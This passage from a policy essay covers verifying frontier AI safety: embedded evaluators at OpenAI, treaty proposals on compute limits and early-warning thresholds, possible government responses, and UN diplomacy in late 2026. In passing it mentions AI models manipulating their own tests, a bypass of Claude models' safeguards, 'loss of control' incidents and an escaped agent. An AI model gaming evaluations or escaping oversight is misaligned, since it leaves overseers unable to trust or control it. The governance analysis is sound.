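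Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, the team will put in about 17 times as much working time as the two researchers in the summer pilot did. The publication terms have also improved. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

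The evaluators still have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who know about a hidden problem from reporting it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

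OpenAI has therefore put evaluators in place, but without the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion, although he praises the choice of organisations. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. It is less clear whether Anthropic has embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic has already taken many of the steps he wants legislators to require. Embedded evaluators are on his list, but they may not be among the steps Anthropic has taken. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold shows that the company has given outsiders access to sensitive data, which is different from having evaluators work there permanently.

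All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would replace them with permanent examiners, like those in large banks and nuclear plants. Within six months, government agencies would publish hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, and the examiners would check that companies had those safeguards. Auditors would then no longer have only a company's own promises to judge it by.

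### Agreements between states

A government that checks its own companies still needs a reason to trust another government's checks. The Venice scientists wanted states to recognise one another's national schemes, and the Beijing statement would have made access to global markets depend on an international audit. Market access is a strong incentive for a country whose companies sell AI abroad, but a much weaker one for a government that develops a model for its army or intelligence services.

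Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, November 2026) that developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Rules about how a model is developed and deployed are easier to check than rules about what it can do. For example, an inspector can establish whether a company kept a training computer off the internet without needing agreement on how dangerous the model is. But a company can follow all these rules and still produce a model that crosses a red line, so capability thresholds are still needed.

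Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the two countries to agree only on avoiding catastrophe and on when to slow down. She previously led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that works against money laundering. Under her pact, states would agree in advance on early warning signs, such as rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop.

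Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that both states do better by complying. In a simple model, a state complies if:

chance of detection × cost if detected > gain from cheating

If inspectors would detect half of all secret programmes, the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. But a government might expect a secret lead in AI to be decisive, in which case no ordinary sanction would be large enough. Early warning thresholds help by allowing earlier detection, when the cheating state has gained less and the other state can still respond, but only if outsiders can see the signs. They may be able to see a rise in chip use, but not a model's attempts to manipulate its tests.

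MIRI's draft treaty limits the computation used in training runs and avoids capability tests almost entirely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is strict, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. Existing models would stay in use. The coalition could respond to violations with sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, action to disrupt the offending project.

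Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable and that only a halt offers acceptable protection. They admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead, risk leaks of secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian power. Someone who expects safeguards to keep pace would find these sacrifices excessive. They also concede that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could weaken the treaty. Wagman's pact requires less of states, so they might accept it sooner, but they would have to agree on what the warning signs mean at the moment when they would lose most by acting on them.

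Any such treaty also needs a way to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a single state may leave. For AI, he recommends a treaty with a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development would be safe. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far. The notice period would give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the treaty were catching up.

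### How far the comparison with arms control holds

Supporters of verification often compare AI with nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian facilities so that states can trust each other's declarations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) builds on this comparison and on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It observes that frontier AI depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Like enriched uranium, chips come from few suppliers, and inspectors can count them.

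The nuclear comparison weakens once a model exists. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make another in minutes, which is impossible with uranium. A developer can also improve a model after an inspection with more training or better tools, whereas a stored warhead keeps roughly the same power. And nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities on which both sides agree, while AI inspectors would have to judge an ability from tests that may underestimate it. The comparison therefore supports limits on computation much better than limits on capability, and it supports limits on computation only while large amounts of computation remain necessary.

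Arms control agreements can also be hard to enforce when a state withdraws. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but this did not make the country give up its weapons. Inspectors can report a breach, but other states still have to decide how to respond.

### What would follow a crossed threshold

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues show that company thresholds fit the first two phases. Developers prepare by announcing their tests, thresholds and safeguards, and monitor by running the tests at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which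 limit losses.

Crossing an early warning threshold gives a government evidence of danger before anyone has been harmed. Governments could respond in several ways, and for most of these, at least one government already has some legal power to act.

| Response | When it is suitable | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | A model reaches a warning threshold | European Commission, which can demand documents; no US federal regulator |
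| More tests or a safety case | Results are inconclusive | European Commission; the US government can ask |
| Limit who may use the model | Safeguards are too weak for general release | European Commission; the US government where export controls apply |
| Withdraw the model | The remaining risk is unacceptable | European Commission; China's Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Halt training | The danger can arise inside the company | The developer; the Chinese government through its wide powers; perhaps the US government under general emergency laws |

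Notification is the least burdensome response, yet most existing rules require it only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's code, for instance, companies report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any incident occurs. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, he wants developers to notify a regulator confidentially when a model has serious cyber capability and exposure is foreseeable, then assess the risk and limit access.

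The US government has already shown that it can restrict a model. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The shutdown lasted 18 days according to Biometric Update and 19 according to De Mooy, who attributes it to an export control order. The order took effect quickly, but it affected far more people than intended, and outsiders could not review the evidence behind it. The government could have avoided many of these problems by agreeing with the company in advance on how to restrict access.

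Nobody has an equally clear power to stop training. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power concerns models on the market. In the United States, the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the existing laws that look most promising for frontier AI, but Congress wrote none of them for this purpose. Amodei has proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, bipartisan bills would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. For now, a halt in training depends mainly on the developer, as it did in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses.

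Governments can also sue, though this is slower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but it is unlikely to end in time to contain a model that has just crossed a threshold.

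The response must also fit how the model is available. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours. If the company has published the weights, a withdrawal order would remove only the copies that law-abiding users delete, so regulators would have to warn likely victims and help them repair their systems. In both cases, recovery should include an independent check before the company resumes. The unverified repairs after the METR and Redwood exercise show how easily this check can be missed.

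### Secrecy, outsiders, capacity and power

Companies fear that an evaluator will take their secrets to a competitor, and governments fear that inspectors will help a rival state. The summer pilot reduced the first risk by giving evaluators devices that never left OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI's terms for the new assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such measures make secrecy a poor reason to refuse all inspection, but they also make inspection less informative, because evaluators who cannot move or publish freely will miss some things and leave out others. International inspectors would need even tighter limits and could perhaps report only whether a site passed.

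Keeping inspectors out may also protect less than it seems to. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models and so has more access to them than the US government. If so, better security would protect the companies' secrets more than keeping out a few American examiners would.

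Rivals who stay outside an agreement are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years. This suggests that an agreement between only those two states could provide useful time, though not a permanent solution. A coalition of democracies without China would provide much less time. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, not just where political trust already exists. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that distrust is a reason to verify, but distrust also makes states less willing to let inspectors in.

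Many governments could not do the work even with full legal powers. Delo reports that the main American testing agency, in the Commerce Department, has a yearly budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The American agency could spend about $250,000 per model if it tested all 59, or $1 million per model if it tested only the 15 most advanced. This is a good reason to filter models first by a measure such as computation.

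OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes strengthening this agency as the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties that must be carried out in sequence and have prerequisites it does not state. For example, a law that requires tests within 30 days achieves little if the agency has no staff or computers to run them. China has more legal power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of its best specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

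A well-funded checking body might instead become too powerful. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will inevitably take more control of frontier AI and warns that this could concentrate power in intelligence agencies or political appointees. He observes that governments often partly reverse such interventions but usually keep some of the control they gained. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball opposes a licensing agency for similar reasons, and because he doubts a single body could understand every risk from such a general technology. He would have private organisations do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

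Private verifiers would spread the power more widely, but they would depend on companies for access and often for income. If they ran the tests while a public authority set the threshold and decided on the response, neither side would control the whole process. Published thresholds, a right of appeal and an expiry date would further limit the authority's power. But Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race ahead.

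### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United Nations has brought many governments into the discussion but has not yet obtained commitments from them. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that countries need not wait for all 193 members to agree before acting. The dialogue covers civilian AI, although Secretary-General António Guterres warned there that the same models and chips are already in military use. The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*).

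In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent verification and common safety limits, as reported in Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that they asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This request from sitting leaders is close to the Venice proposal.

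Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The text is not binding and sets no thresholds, so it is not yet clear when the proposed institution should convene its members.

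The United States and China separately agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other after their presidents met in September, and they planned further talks for November. The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. Delo points out that neither government reliably receives the necessary information from its own companies. No American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and a White House group designing reporting mechanisms has no regulatory power. China has sent officials into its laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, though both Wagman's pact and MIRI's treaty would probably need some form of inspection.

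The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December and are very unlikely to in the remaining weeks. On 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His target is almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, and a framework of principles need not contain any red lines. He will not be in office to press for it, as he is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, but its purpose is to build support for the dialogue in May.
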